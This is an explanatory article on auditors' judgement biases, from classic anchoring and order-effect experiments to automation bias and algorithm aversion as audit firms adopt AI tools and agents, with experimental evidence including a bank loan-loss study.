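# Auditors' judgement biases when they work with AI and other new technology

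## How auditors reach judgements, and the biases known before AI

In an audit of financial statements, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the company's finances. Management prepares the accounts, and the audit exists largely for investors and lenders, who have to decide whether to believe them but mostly cannot look inside the business. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, credits auditors in *The Moral Backbone of the Capital Markets* with the confidence that lets people back a billion-dollar share offering or save a little each month for retirement. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of a guarantee, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud big enough to sway a reader's decisions.

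Audit firms staff each job as a pyramid. Staff auditors, usually in their first few years, do most of the testing. A senior runs the daily work and reviews what the staff produce. A manager oversees several audits at once and handles the harder accounting questions, and a partner signs the opinion and is responsible for it. Some teams also call in a specialist, such as a property valuer, whose work they use as evidence. The team records what it tested and concluded in documents called working papers. Each level reviews the papers from the level below, so a reviewer sees the evidence largely as the person below chose to record it.

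The international standard ISA 200 defines professional judgement as the use of training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions during an audit, and professional scepticism as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. *Auditor's Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing* (Tashkovski and Zdolšek, 2026) finds that auditors use judgement at every stage, from the initial risk assessment to the final opinion. The earliest decisions affect the later ones, because in risk assessment the team decides where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and concentrates its work there.

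The auditor then decides how much to test, partly by arithmetic. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that no more than 5% of a large batch of invoices contain an error, and who expects to find no errors, must test 59 invoices, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. If the auditor can tolerate errors in 10% of invoices, 29 are enough. The auditor chooses the tolerable error rate in light of the risk assessment.

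Complex estimates, which are figures in the accounts that rest on uncertain assumptions, are even harder to judge. The standard example is a bank's allowance for loan losses, which depends on how many borrowers will default and how much their collateral will sell for. Management proposes a number, the auditor tests the assumptions, and if the number looks wrong, the auditor recommends a correction, called a proposed adjustment. Auditors also have to judge anomalies, such as sales rising by a fifth while delivery costs stay flat. The finance director offers an explanation, and someone on the audit team, often a junior member, has to decide whether to accept it or investigate further.

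### Why auditors rarely learn whether they were right

Auditors seldom find out that a judgement was wrong, whereas a doctor who misreads a scan often does. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing* (Joyce and Biddle, 1981) pointed out that the information auditors collect is rarely perfectly reliable, or perfectly predictive of the "true" state of the accounts. That state can remain unclear even after the outcome is known. If a bank sets aside £44 million for bad loans and loses £55 million, the allowance may have been too low from the start, or the economy may have worsened after the auditor signed. A companion paper, *Are Auditors' Judgments Sufficiently Regressive?* (Joyce and Biddle, 1981), added that auditors face legal liability when the accounts later prove materially wrong, so when they do learn of a mistake, it may be from a court.

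Auditors also get lopsided feedback. An auditor who investigates a false alarm learns within days that it was false and has overspent the budget, but one who accepts a misstatement usually hears nothing. Auditors uncover about 3% of corporate frauds, according to Association of Certified Fraud Examiners figures in Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures*. Many frauds are thefts too small to matter to the accounts as a whole, so it is easy to read too much into this figure, but it gives an idea of how seldom auditors see an audit expose a hidden fraud.

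A judgement bias is a systematic tendency to depart from what the evidence supports, and auditors find it hard to see in themselves. Random errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel out over many auditors, whereas a bias pushes their judgements in the same direction. Researchers can test for bias without knowing the right answer by giving two groups of auditors the same evidence and changing one thing that should make no difference. If the groups' average judgements differ by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant change has influenced some of the auditors.

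### The classic experiments

Anchoring means staying too close to a number seen first. Joyce and Biddle tested auditors for it with a question about fraud, which Collins uses as a textbook case in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*. One group first answered whether significant fraud by senior executives occurs in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies that the largest firms audit. A second group answered the same question with 200 in place of 10. Both groups then gave their own estimates. The first group's estimates averaged about 16.5 per 1,000 and the second's about 43, though the starting numbers carried no information.

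Few auditors know the statistics on executive fraud well, so an arbitrary number could easily sway their estimates. In 1982 Kinney and Uecker found anchoring in two tasks closer to everyday audit work. One was analytical review, in which auditors compare recorded figures with what they would expect. The other was compliance testing, in which they infer from a sample whether the client's controls operate. For analytical review, Kinney and Uecker advised auditors to form an expectation of each figure before considering the client's recorded one, which is awkward because the accounts normally arrive with every figure filled in. For compliance testing, they offered a judgement procedure that reduced the effect, and the American accountants' institute drew on those results when it wrote its standard on audit sampling.

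The order in which auditors receive evidence can also affect their judgements. *Sequential Belief Revision in Auditing* (Alison and Robert Ashton, 1988) reported a series of experiments in which practising auditors started from a stated level of belief and revised it as they received new items of evidence. When the evidence was mixed, later items counted for more: auditors who read the favourable items first and the unfavourable ones last ended up more pessimistic than those who read the same items in reverse order. Order made little difference when all the items pointed in one direction.

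A model by the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth accounts for this pattern. Bad news removes a share of a person's current belief, while good news closes a share of the remaining gap to certainty. If an auditor is 60% confident in a client's controls and each share is 40%, good news followed by bad news raises confidence to 76% and then cuts it to about 46%. In the opposite order, confidence drops to 36% and then rises to about 62%. The order changes the final confidence by 16 points because bad news lowers a high belief more than a low one, and good news raises a low belief more than a high one.

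Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over-reliance on Negative Information*, connected order effects with anchoring, proposing that auditors start with an initial mindset and adjust it in response to the evidence. In a laboratory experiment, auditors started with a negative mindset and relied too heavily on negative information. Students showed no such internal anchor, which suggests that auditors acquire it through their work. Missing an error has far worse consequences for an auditor than a false alarm, which is a reason to test more, but it does not make an error more likely to exist.

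Dilution occurs when irrelevant evidence weakens a judgement. In *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (1992), Karl Hackenbrack had auditors rate the risk of fraudulent reporting at client companies. Ratings based on relevant facts alone were more extreme than ratings based on the same facts mixed with neutral details about the business. A common explanation is that people judge how closely the whole description resembles a typical fraud case, and each neutral detail slightly reduces the resemblance. Lombardi later studied the effect in a dissertation on less experienced auditors, some of whom worked with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. A subset of the auditors thought aloud as they worked so that Lombardi could trace how the program affected the bias.

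Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or overweight evidence that fits a conclusion one already favours. The evidence for it is more mixed than its fame suggests. In *The Impact of Hypothesis-Testing Strategies on Auditors' Use of Judgment Data* (1984), Thomas Kida gave experienced auditors a case about a company that might fail. Some had to consider whether it would fail, others whether it would stay in business, and each auditor listed the facts that seemed relevant. The wording shifted the lists only modestly towards the hypothesis in the question, and both groups focused on signs of failure. This may reflect a professional pessimism similar to the one Morris measured. If so, confirmation bias is a greater danger when an auditor starts with a comfortable belief, such as that last year's method was fine or that the finance director's explanation makes sense.

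The outcome effect is the tendency of people who evaluate auditors to rate a decision by its result, even when the decision was equally sound either way. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and three colleagues asked evaluators to assess a subordinate who had spent extra time investigating a suspicious inconsistency. Evaluators rated the subordinate lower when the investigation found no misstatement than when it found one, although the decision to investigate was equally reasonable in both cases. Junior auditors may therefore learn that scepticism is rewarded only when it uncovers a misstatement, which it usually does not.

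A good impression of one feature can also influence how people judge unrelated ones, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. An auditor who leaves a strategy briefing thinking the company is well run may then judge an unusual change in its inventory too leniently.

None of these classic experiments gave auditors an answer generated by a machine. In 2023 Danielle Lombardi, Janice Sipior and Shane Dannemiller published *Auditor Judgment Bias Research*, a trend analysis of 50 years of work on such biases that also covers the arrival of new technology. They warn that technology may worsen known biases or create new ones. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022) had already concluded, in *The effects of person specific task and environmental factors on digital transformation*, that existing research did not sufficiently address how data analytics tools affect auditors' judgement.

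### The tools auditors use in 2026

Audit data analytics, the oldest of the current tools, are software tests that search a client's data for patterns and anomalies. Their main attraction is that they can cover more of the data than a sample does. Alkan observes in *Audit's not so secret agents* that sampling was always a compromise, because nobody could check everything. KPMG, one of the Big Four firms that audit most large listed companies (the others are Deloitte, EY and PwC), now promotes "population-level analysis" on its Clara platform as a way to catch what a sample may miss. PwC Australia (2025) made a similar promise when it began moving clients to a new audit platform built around AI.

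Analysis of every transaction produces far more oddities than a team can follow up, so the firms add software that ranks them. By 2023 KPMG was advertising a tool that scores individual transactions from high risk to low. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the British audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a newer design, in which a hypothetical firm wants to pick the sales contracts most likely to contain a revenue error. A language model reads each contract and extracts passages that may signal risk. Some signals, such as a refund clause, are recorded only as present or absent. The model evaluates others a second time, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. A separate component turns the results into a score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a set threshold. Technical teams at the firm choose the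 weights and the threshold, so they now largely make a decision that an audit senior might once have made.

Generative AI, which produces text in response to instructions, mostly helps with reading and writing. In another of the FRC's examples, a model summarises each meeting in a year of board minutes, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the summaries with the themes. The auditor still has to read the minutes. Agents are more ambitious AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some freedom to decide how. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building agents into the platform that 130,000 of its people use on 160,000 audits, and that it expected the technology to support all audit activities by 2028. Alkan reports that EY's agents could then help to assign tasks, raise review notes and send requests to clients, and that agents for gathering evidence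 and preparing working papers were due later in the year. Deloitte (2026) followed in June with a network of agents for nearly 85,000 audit staff.

The work of junior staff changes first. In the Wall Street Journal's *CPAs' Role in Key Part of Audits Fades*, Mark Maurer (2026) described how people had done routine testing for years. They pulled a limited sample of payroll items or expenses, copied the data into a spreadsheet, applied the audit guidelines and marked each item as a pass or a fail. KPMG told Maurer that it planned to take people out of that step entirely and have "orchestration agents" do the testing, each managing perhaps more than 20 other agents. It planned a pilot in the summer of 2026 and full use on certain tests the year after. People would still review the results, assess risk and work on data collection. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase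 for Audits* (2026) adds that the firm meant to use the agents on physical assets such as equipment and warehouses, and on revenue processes.

Some leaders at the big firms told Maurer that AI agents would contribute 20% to 30% of a typical audit by 2029. A PwC tool that matches one set of records against another could handle 30 types of document, up from only basic PDFs six months earlier. EY was piloting a process in which its agents make a preliminary selection of items and ask the client's agents for the supporting documents. A person then reviews the resulting working papers. Deloitte was more guarded in public and stressed human judgement and accountability.

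The firms tend to say that AI does the routine work and people make the judgements. In EY's *Why human judgement remains at the core of AI-enabled audits*, AI supports the low-risk areas and experienced people handle those where complexity or management bias may be present. But AI is starting to take on work that involves judgement. PwC told Maurer that it was testing agents on checking whether companies had properly recorded revenue for pharmaceutical rebates, and that it expected agents to take on more judgement over time. In November 2026 KPMG reported on a trial audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized British listed companies, in which agents worked alongside human staff and performed nearly as well (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*). KPMG also said that the technology had produced better questions than its accountants about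 some parts of the client's finances, though the audit still needed human intervention (The Irish Times, 2026, *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*).

Most of this evidence comes from the firms themselves, which have a commercial interest in promoting their audits, and the number of staff with access to a platform doesn't show how many judgements it has influenced. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026) commissioned researchers from two British business schools to spend a year studying generative AI at Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier accounting firm. They surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals, held 50 in-depth interviews and wrote four case studies. The most common uses were routine, with 53% using it to write emails and edit text and 46% to summarise meetings or documents. A third used it for spreadsheets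 or other software-based tasks. While 74% said it sped up their tasks, only 22% reported a substantial increase in their overall rate of work, and 72% worried that it could produce errors or wrong decisions.

That survey involved only one firm, and not all the respondents were auditors. A separate survey by the audit software vendor Caseware, covered in Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*, found that 66% of auditors used AI in select functions and 88% agreed, at least to some degree, that it could undermine professional judgement. Neither survey measured whether the worried respondents checked the output more carefully. People's stated trust in a tool can differ from how they use its answers, so the experimental literature has separate terms for that behaviour.

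### Two ways to misuse the same advice

Reliance is how far a judgement observably moves towards a source's output. Automation bias is favouring a system's output, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. Both the FRC and Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Artificial Intelligence and trust in the Chartered Accountancy profession* list it among the risks of AI. It leads to errors of commission, where an auditor follows wrong output, and errors of omission, where an auditor misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's advice less weight than identical advice from a person. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

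Suppose an auditor, after a first look at the file, thinks that a bank needs a loan loss allowance of £46 million. An AI tool then estimates £52 million, which is the figure the evidence supports. The auditor moves only to £47 million, leaving the allowance £5 million short, but would have gone to £50 million if a human specialist had supplied the same estimate. Giving the estimate less weight because it came from an AI tool is called algorithm aversion.

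Now suppose the tool used out-of-date property values, and newer valuations in the same file support the original £46 million, but the auditor still moves to £51 million. This is automation bias, specifically an error of commission. If the auditor had instead missed an insolvency notice in the bank's correspondence because the tool raised no alert about a large borrower, that would have been an error of omission. In both the first case and this one, the auditor's mistake was how far they moved the figure. They should have moved it by the full £6 million in the first case and left it unchanged in this one.

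An auditor who always splits the difference would estimate £49 million both times, £3 million too low in one case and £3 million too high in the other. These errors average to zero, so the auditor would appear to have no bias.

An auditor can show algorithm aversion and automation bias at the same time, because the two are judged against different standards. Algorithm aversion means giving a machine less weight than a human who offers the same advice, while automation bias means giving the machine's output more weight than the rest of the evidence justifies. If a human specialist's faulty figure of £52 million would have moved the auditor's estimate to £51 million, and the same figure from a tool moves it only to £49 million, the auditor has given the tool less weight than the specialist, but the estimate is still £3 million higher than the rest of the evidence supports.

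## The view that auditors trust automated output too much

Regulators and professional bodies worry mainly that auditors will trust their tools too readily. ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns in *Overreliance on automation* that auditors who used to analyse data themselves may end up passively evaluating an AI's analyses and lose their sense of the wider context. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, cautioned against automation bias in 2021, and the PCAOB's acting chair gave a similar warning in December 2025, according to Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real so is the new risk*.

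The argument that auditors trust automated output too much is strongest when the tool is good, and it doesn't depend on auditors being lazy. Suppose a language model summarises sales contracts for an audit team, and a person needs 20 minutes to check a summary against its contract. If the model gets one contract in ten wrong, the team finds an error for every 200 minutes of checking. If it gets one in 200 wrong, finding an error takes about 67 hours. A conscientious auditor would spend well over a working week to find a single mistake, which might be too small to matter. Skipping the checks would save that time, and the auditor would probably never hear about the mistake.

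Auditors can sensibly skip some checks, such as re-adding a spreadsheet by hand. Skipping a check becomes over-reliance when the auditor could have found evidence against the output and the possible misstatement was large enough to justify looking.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

The idea came from aviation. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots with this checklist followed it, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. A quarter of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, which shows that some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this as the seminal study.

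Mosier's group later defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the cue can be an instruction or the lack of one. For example, a pilot using autopilot may not notice the plane drifting off its planned altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows it. The auditor who missed the insolvency notice made the same kind of mistake.

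Researchers disagree about why people rely too much on automated output. Skitka and colleagues (2000) argued that people do it to save mental effort, and can do so without believing the computer is wiser than they are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) instead blamed overtrust, meaning more confidence in the system than its reliability deserves. Both accounts may be right in different conditions. In early experiments by Skitka's group, all the relevant data were easy to see, and believing that computers were superior strongly predicted who would follow a recommendation that the data contradicted. Skitka and colleagues thought that attention and effort mattered much more than belief once information became harder to obtain. Audit evidence is often scattered across contracts, emails and board minutes, so saving effort probably explains much of any over-reliance among auditors.

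Jovchevski and colleagues turn these two explanations into two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting easily available evidence. In the strong form, they follow the system despite knowing about contrary evidence. With the tool that valued a bank's collateral at out-of-date prices, an auditor who never opens the newer valuations shows the weak form, and one who reads them and still adopts the tool's figure shows the strong form. Putting the valuations on the same screen as the tool's estimate might help the first auditor, but it is less likely to help the second, who has already read them.

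Jovchevski and colleagues also don't count a failure to check as automation bias if the operator has an unreasonable workload. A junior auditor with one hour to review 40 contracts would fall outside their definition, though investors would be no better protected than if the auditor were biased.

### How a finished answer replaces the search

An auditor who does the work by hand sees the evidence before reaching a conclusion. To estimate what a borrower's warehouse would sell for, for example, the auditor has to open the valuation and may notice that it is two years old. When a tool makes the estimate, the auditor sees the result first, and checking the valuation becomes a separate task that the auditor does only if it seems worth the time.

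The tool's answer also looks finished. A junior colleague's work tends to show signs of trouble, such as a half-completed schedule or a query in the margin, and the reviewer can ask how sure the junior is. Steven Shaw of the Wharton School, an American business school, told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". A language model can write as smooth a memo about a badly supported estimate as about a well-supported one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims, and that the probabilities a model uses to choose its words do not measure how likely an accounting conclusion is to be correct.

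Responsibility may then start to feel shared, because each person has a reason to assume that somebody else is doing the checking. The auditor knows that specialists at the firm built and tested the tool, and that a manager will review the file. The manager knows that the auditor has already looked at it.

The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner, and some of it contradicts the argument. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, accounting students stood in for inexperienced auditors and either worked alone, divided the work with a colleague, or divided it with a technological tool. The students who shared with a colleague did significantly worse than both other groups, and lower engagement seemed to be part of the reason. If people slackened whenever they shared a job, the students who shared with the tool should also have done worse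 than those who worked alone. Perhaps people leave work to other people more readily than to machines, at least when they are students and the tool is unfamiliar.

At the end of this process, the auditor reads the tool's conclusion, finds it plausible and records it as reviewed. The auditor never opens the contrary evidence, and so never notices that it conflicts with the output. Making checks compulsory may not change this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* notes that such checks can become "ceremonial", or can even make users more attached to a view that was wrong from the start.

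### The same work from a tool and from a colleague

*Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022) reports the most direct test of this account with auditors. Auditors in the experiment had to rely on audit work that some learned was done by an automated tool and others by a member of the audit team. The work was the same, but auditors were less sceptical when it came from the tool. This result concerned structured audit tasks, according to Tilburg University's summary of the dissertation containing the experiment, *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions*.

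The work was identical, so its quality can't explain the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show which auditors had the right level of scepticism. People get tired, copy figures wrongly and sometimes sign off tests they never finished. Software is less prone to these failings in a structured task, so auditors may have been partly right to be less sceptical of the tool. The result is the opposite of algorithm aversion and suggests automation bias, but proving that bias would require showing that auditors follow the tool despite evidence that it is wrong.

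Peters also tested a remedy. Automation did less harm to the scepticism of auditors who were in a "counterarguing mindset", in which people generate arguments against what they are told. This fits the idea that a finished answer stops the search for evidence, because auditors have to start searching again to think of reasons why the answer might be wrong. It fits less well with the idea that the auditors had calmly judged the tool to be more reliable, since a change of mindset doesn't change the tool's reliability. Still, more scepticism is useful only if auditors direct it at the right things, because those who argue with everything will also spend hours on sound work.

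Peters then checked whether the loss of vigilance carried over into later tasks, and found no evidence that it did. The auditors seem to have relaxed where a tool had done the work and gone back to normal afterwards. One null result can't rule out a small effect, or the gradual loss of skill that some people fear from months of using the tool. But it counts against the more alarming version of the over-reliance view, in which automation makes auditors less vigilant in general.

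In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two further experiments and predict a different outcome for generative AI. They expect it to make auditors feel less competent, less in control of their work and less connected to colleagues. They predict that the resulting loss of motivation will harm auditors' work on the next task, even if they do it without the AI.

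In the first experiment, junior auditors would either assess loan losses themselves or watch a system like ChatGPT do most of the work and record the result, and would then answer questions about their motivation. In the second, more senior auditors would start the same way and then judge the loan loss allowance of a different client. Holmstrom and Peters planned to include problems in that second case. Auditors could spot some from prominent facts, such as market conditions, but could find others only by connecting separate facts, such as the returns on a type of asset and developments where the asset is located. They hoped to recruit 120 auditors for each experiment and to record how long each auditor spent on each piece of information. If using generative AI reduces effort in later work, the auditors who had used it should miss more of the problems that require connecting facts.

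### What people do when the AI is wrong

Holmstrom and Peters planned to put the errors in the client's estimate, while the AI's own work would be correct. A more direct test of over-reliance would give auditors AI output that contains errors and count how many they caught. Very few such experiments exist for generative AI. When Holmstrom and Peters wrote their proposal, they knew of no evidence on how generative AI affects the quality of auditors' judgements.

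Related experiments have used older tools. In one, auditors worked through a valuation with planted errors after hearing that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market (Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*). In another, 26% of people who had inherited a data analytics test called for more work, against 54% of those who had developed it themselves (AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*). Neither experiment shows how auditors treat a confident, well-written but wrong answer from a language model. The best evidence on that comes from people who are not auditors.

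Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment therefore supports both older explanations, that people want to save effort and that they trust automation too much. Bengio and colleagues caution that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

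In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. Their three experiments used seven questions of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. The best-known example asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10p, but the answer is 5p.

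For each question, participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ask it as much as they liked before typing in their own answer.

The first experiment, in a university laboratory, included 238 people who had the chatbot and 121 who did not. The third recruited 450 people online and gave some of them immediate feedback and a reward for correct answers. In that experiment, the chatbot was unavailable on one randomly placed question, which served as the comparison. The table shows the share of questions participants answered correctly. The chatbot columns include questions on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't use it.

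| Group | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. Many people give the same wrong answers unaided, so this figure doesn't measure how much harm the chatbot did. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points. Participants opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If it affected them only on those questions, it turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27% of the time, on balance. That is well below 79.8%, but still a lot of harm for an optional tool.

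Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. The same effect would be harmful in an audit, because an auditor who feels sure of a figure has less reason to test it further.

Deadlines are a normal part of audit work, and the second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it did not noticeably make them more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 74.6% of the time without a time limit and 72.3% of the time with one.

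Rewards and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. But they also did much better on questions without the chatbot, which suggests they had become better at the puzzles themselves. Their results still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. The gap in accuracy between questions where it was right and questions where it was wrong narrowed only from about 38 percentage points to about 36.

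### From puzzles to audit files

Someone solving puzzles online has little to lose, whereas an auditor who misses a misstatement may face a regulator or a court. The third experiment gives some reason to think that such stakes would help. But it combined the reward with immediate feedback, which auditors seldom get, so it can't show which of the two helped.

Auditors showed professional pessimism in the older experiments, so they may also question a reassuring answer more readily than a member of the public would. The same habit could make them too quick to accept an AI's claim that something is wrong, because they are looking for problems.

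Pilots and radiologists are more like auditors than puzzle-solvers are, because they are trained professionals doing familiar work with serious consequences. The pilots in the engine-fire study had instruments in front of them that contradicted the checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists of every experience level significantly less accurate at reading mammograms. These results are strong evidence that professional training is not enough to prevent automation bias. But unlike a pilot with an engine on fire, an auditor who doubts a figure can usually take the time to ask the client for another document.

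In the puzzle experiments, people could also ignore the chatbot, and many did. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly between questions where it would have been right and questions where it would have been wrong. The people who used it more often already trusted AI more. Audit firms build AI into software that everyone has to use, so its output also reaches auditors who would never have asked for it. Those auditors may be harder to persuade than the participants who chose to use the chatbot, so 80% is a poor guess at how often auditors in general would follow a wrong answer.

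The chatbot's error rate is a bigger problem for the comparison. Shaw and Nave made it give wrong answers about half the time, and no firm would keep an audit tool that failed so often. A better tool produces fewer errors for auditors to miss, but it also gives them less practice at spotting errors and less reason to look. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is statistically better than oneself can be the best policy. Neither their experiments nor Peters's can show how auditors behave with a tool that is right 199 times out of 200, where the argument about the cost of checking is strongest.

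Deloitte, one of the Big Four, failed to catch errors from generative AI in a review for the Australian government. It had to correct the review after an expert in welfare law noticed references to studies that did not exist, a false quotation from a judge and an invented reference to a court decision. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model for at least part of the work (Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*). The government said the main substance of the review still stood. AB Magazine's *AI content review is crucial* argues that when AI errors reach publication, somebody has probably reviewed the text, but too vaguely to catch them. Deloitte's review was not an audit of financial statements. Firms also don't publish the errors their reviewers catch, so one case can't show how often reviewers miss them.

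## The view that auditors discount evidence from AI

An AI tool is most useful to an auditor when its figure differs from management's, because a matching figure leaves the accounts unchanged. The difference gives the auditor a reason to challenge management, but investors benefit only if the auditor does so.

When an estimate from the audit firm's own AI tool conflicts with management's, doubting the tool is easier than challenging management. The finance director usually knows the business better than the auditor, has an explanation ready and doesn't want to report a lower profit. Doubting the tool can also feel like professional scepticism, but an auditor who dismisses a sound estimate from it ends up accepting management's.

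Auditors sometimes discount evidence from human experts too. The working paper *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (Joe, Commerford and colleagues, 2019) cites PCAOB inspection findings that auditors frequently fail to consider a valuation specialist's evidence against the client's figure. If auditors discount evidence from machines even more than evidence from people, replacing specialists with an equally accurate AI system would make this failure more common.

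Researchers had already found such a discount outside auditing. In a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, people forecasting share prices gave the same advice less weight when they thought it came from a statistical model rather than a person. When Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) asked people to predict how well students would do, participants preferred their own predictions, or another person's, to an algorithm's, even after feedback showed that the algorithm was consistently more accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also reviews experiments in which people preferred the machine's advice, but notes that aversion to such advice is often stronger among experts in the subject.

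### One bank and two sources of evidence

The best-known test with auditors is the experiment in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), published in the Journal of Accounting Research. The figures below come from the 2019 working paper. The participants were 170 Big Four audit seniors with an average of four years in public accounting. Each played the auditor in charge of auditing Heartland National Bank, a fictional lender.

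Heartland, a bank, had lent against commercial property. Prices had risen quickly, so many of its property valuations were out of date. The bank and its auditors agreed that the old values needed raising, but the bank had raised them by more than the audit firm's evidence supported. Higher property values let the bank set aside less for loan losses and report a higher profit. Heartland had potentially overstated its earnings by $28 million, according to that evidence.

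Every participant received the same evidence from the audit firm. Some read that the firm's in-house valuation specialists had produced it, and others that the firm's AI system, Amadeus, had. The researchers tried to make the two sources sound equally respectable. The specialists had advanced degrees and long experience of auditing loans. A large technology company had helped to build Amadeus, with input from specialists who had similar qualifications. The firm had invested heavily in both sources, considered them "reasonably accurate" and approved them as sources of audit evidence.

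The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgement, drawing on recent sales, local trends and conversations with brokers. In the more structured version, management applied monthly figures from two property price indices. Office values in Indianapolis, for example, rose by 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.8% in the last three months of the year, so a building worth $10 million at the end of September would be worth about $10.23 million at the end of December.

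The index method could still be biased, although it looks more rigorous. The audit firm had used three indices, and management had picked the two most aggressive. The bank's property values were the same in both versions, so the index method's extra structure did not make them more likely to be right.

Finally, the auditors learned that management was confident in its method and preferred not to make an adjustment. The auditors then proposed their own adjustment. The table shows the average proposed adjustment for each group, in millions of dollars.

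| Bank's estimation process | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI system | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less structured | 22.13 | 19.94 | 2.19 |
| More structured | 19.81 | 11.20 | 8.61 |

When the bank's process was more structured, auditors proposed about 71% of the full $28 million adjustment if the evidence came from human specialists, but only 40% if it came from the AI. If the firm's evidence was right and the bank booked these amounts, its earnings would remain overstated by about $8 million in the first case and $17 million in the second.

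Discounting the AI therefore meant siding with the client. The firm's evidence was the main reason to change the bank's figure, and every dollar an auditor took off the adjustment stayed in the bank's reported profit. Management's confidence should not have reduced the adjustment. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) explains that a client's unsupported disagreement is an opinion and not audit evidence, so under auditing standards it should carry no weight in the auditor's estimate.

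Joe and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a theory of how people handle conflicting evidence. When one side becomes more persuasive, people give it more weight and the other side less. The researchers expected this trade-off to be steeper when the other side's evidence came from a machine. In the experiment, a more structured process at the bank cut the proposed adjustment by $2.3 million when auditors had evidence from human specialists, and by $8.7 million when they had it from the AI.

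After proposing their adjustments, the auditors rated the quality of management's evidence. They rated it higher when the process was more structured, whichever source their own firm had used. But higher ratings went with significantly smaller adjustments only among auditors with AI evidence. AI seems to have made auditors more willing to defer to the client's evidence, without making that evidence look better to them. Because the ratings came after the adjustments, though, some auditors may have chosen them to justify their decisions.

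### How firm the result is

The main prediction was that the gap between human and AI evidence would depend on how structured the process was, which statisticians call an interaction. The gap was $8.61 million with the more structured process and $2.19 million with the less structured one, a difference of $6.42 million. The standard errors in the working paper imply a 95% confidence interval from about $0.1 million to $12.8 million, so the effect could be large or almost zero. The working paper reports a p-value of 0.02 from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give just under 0.05.

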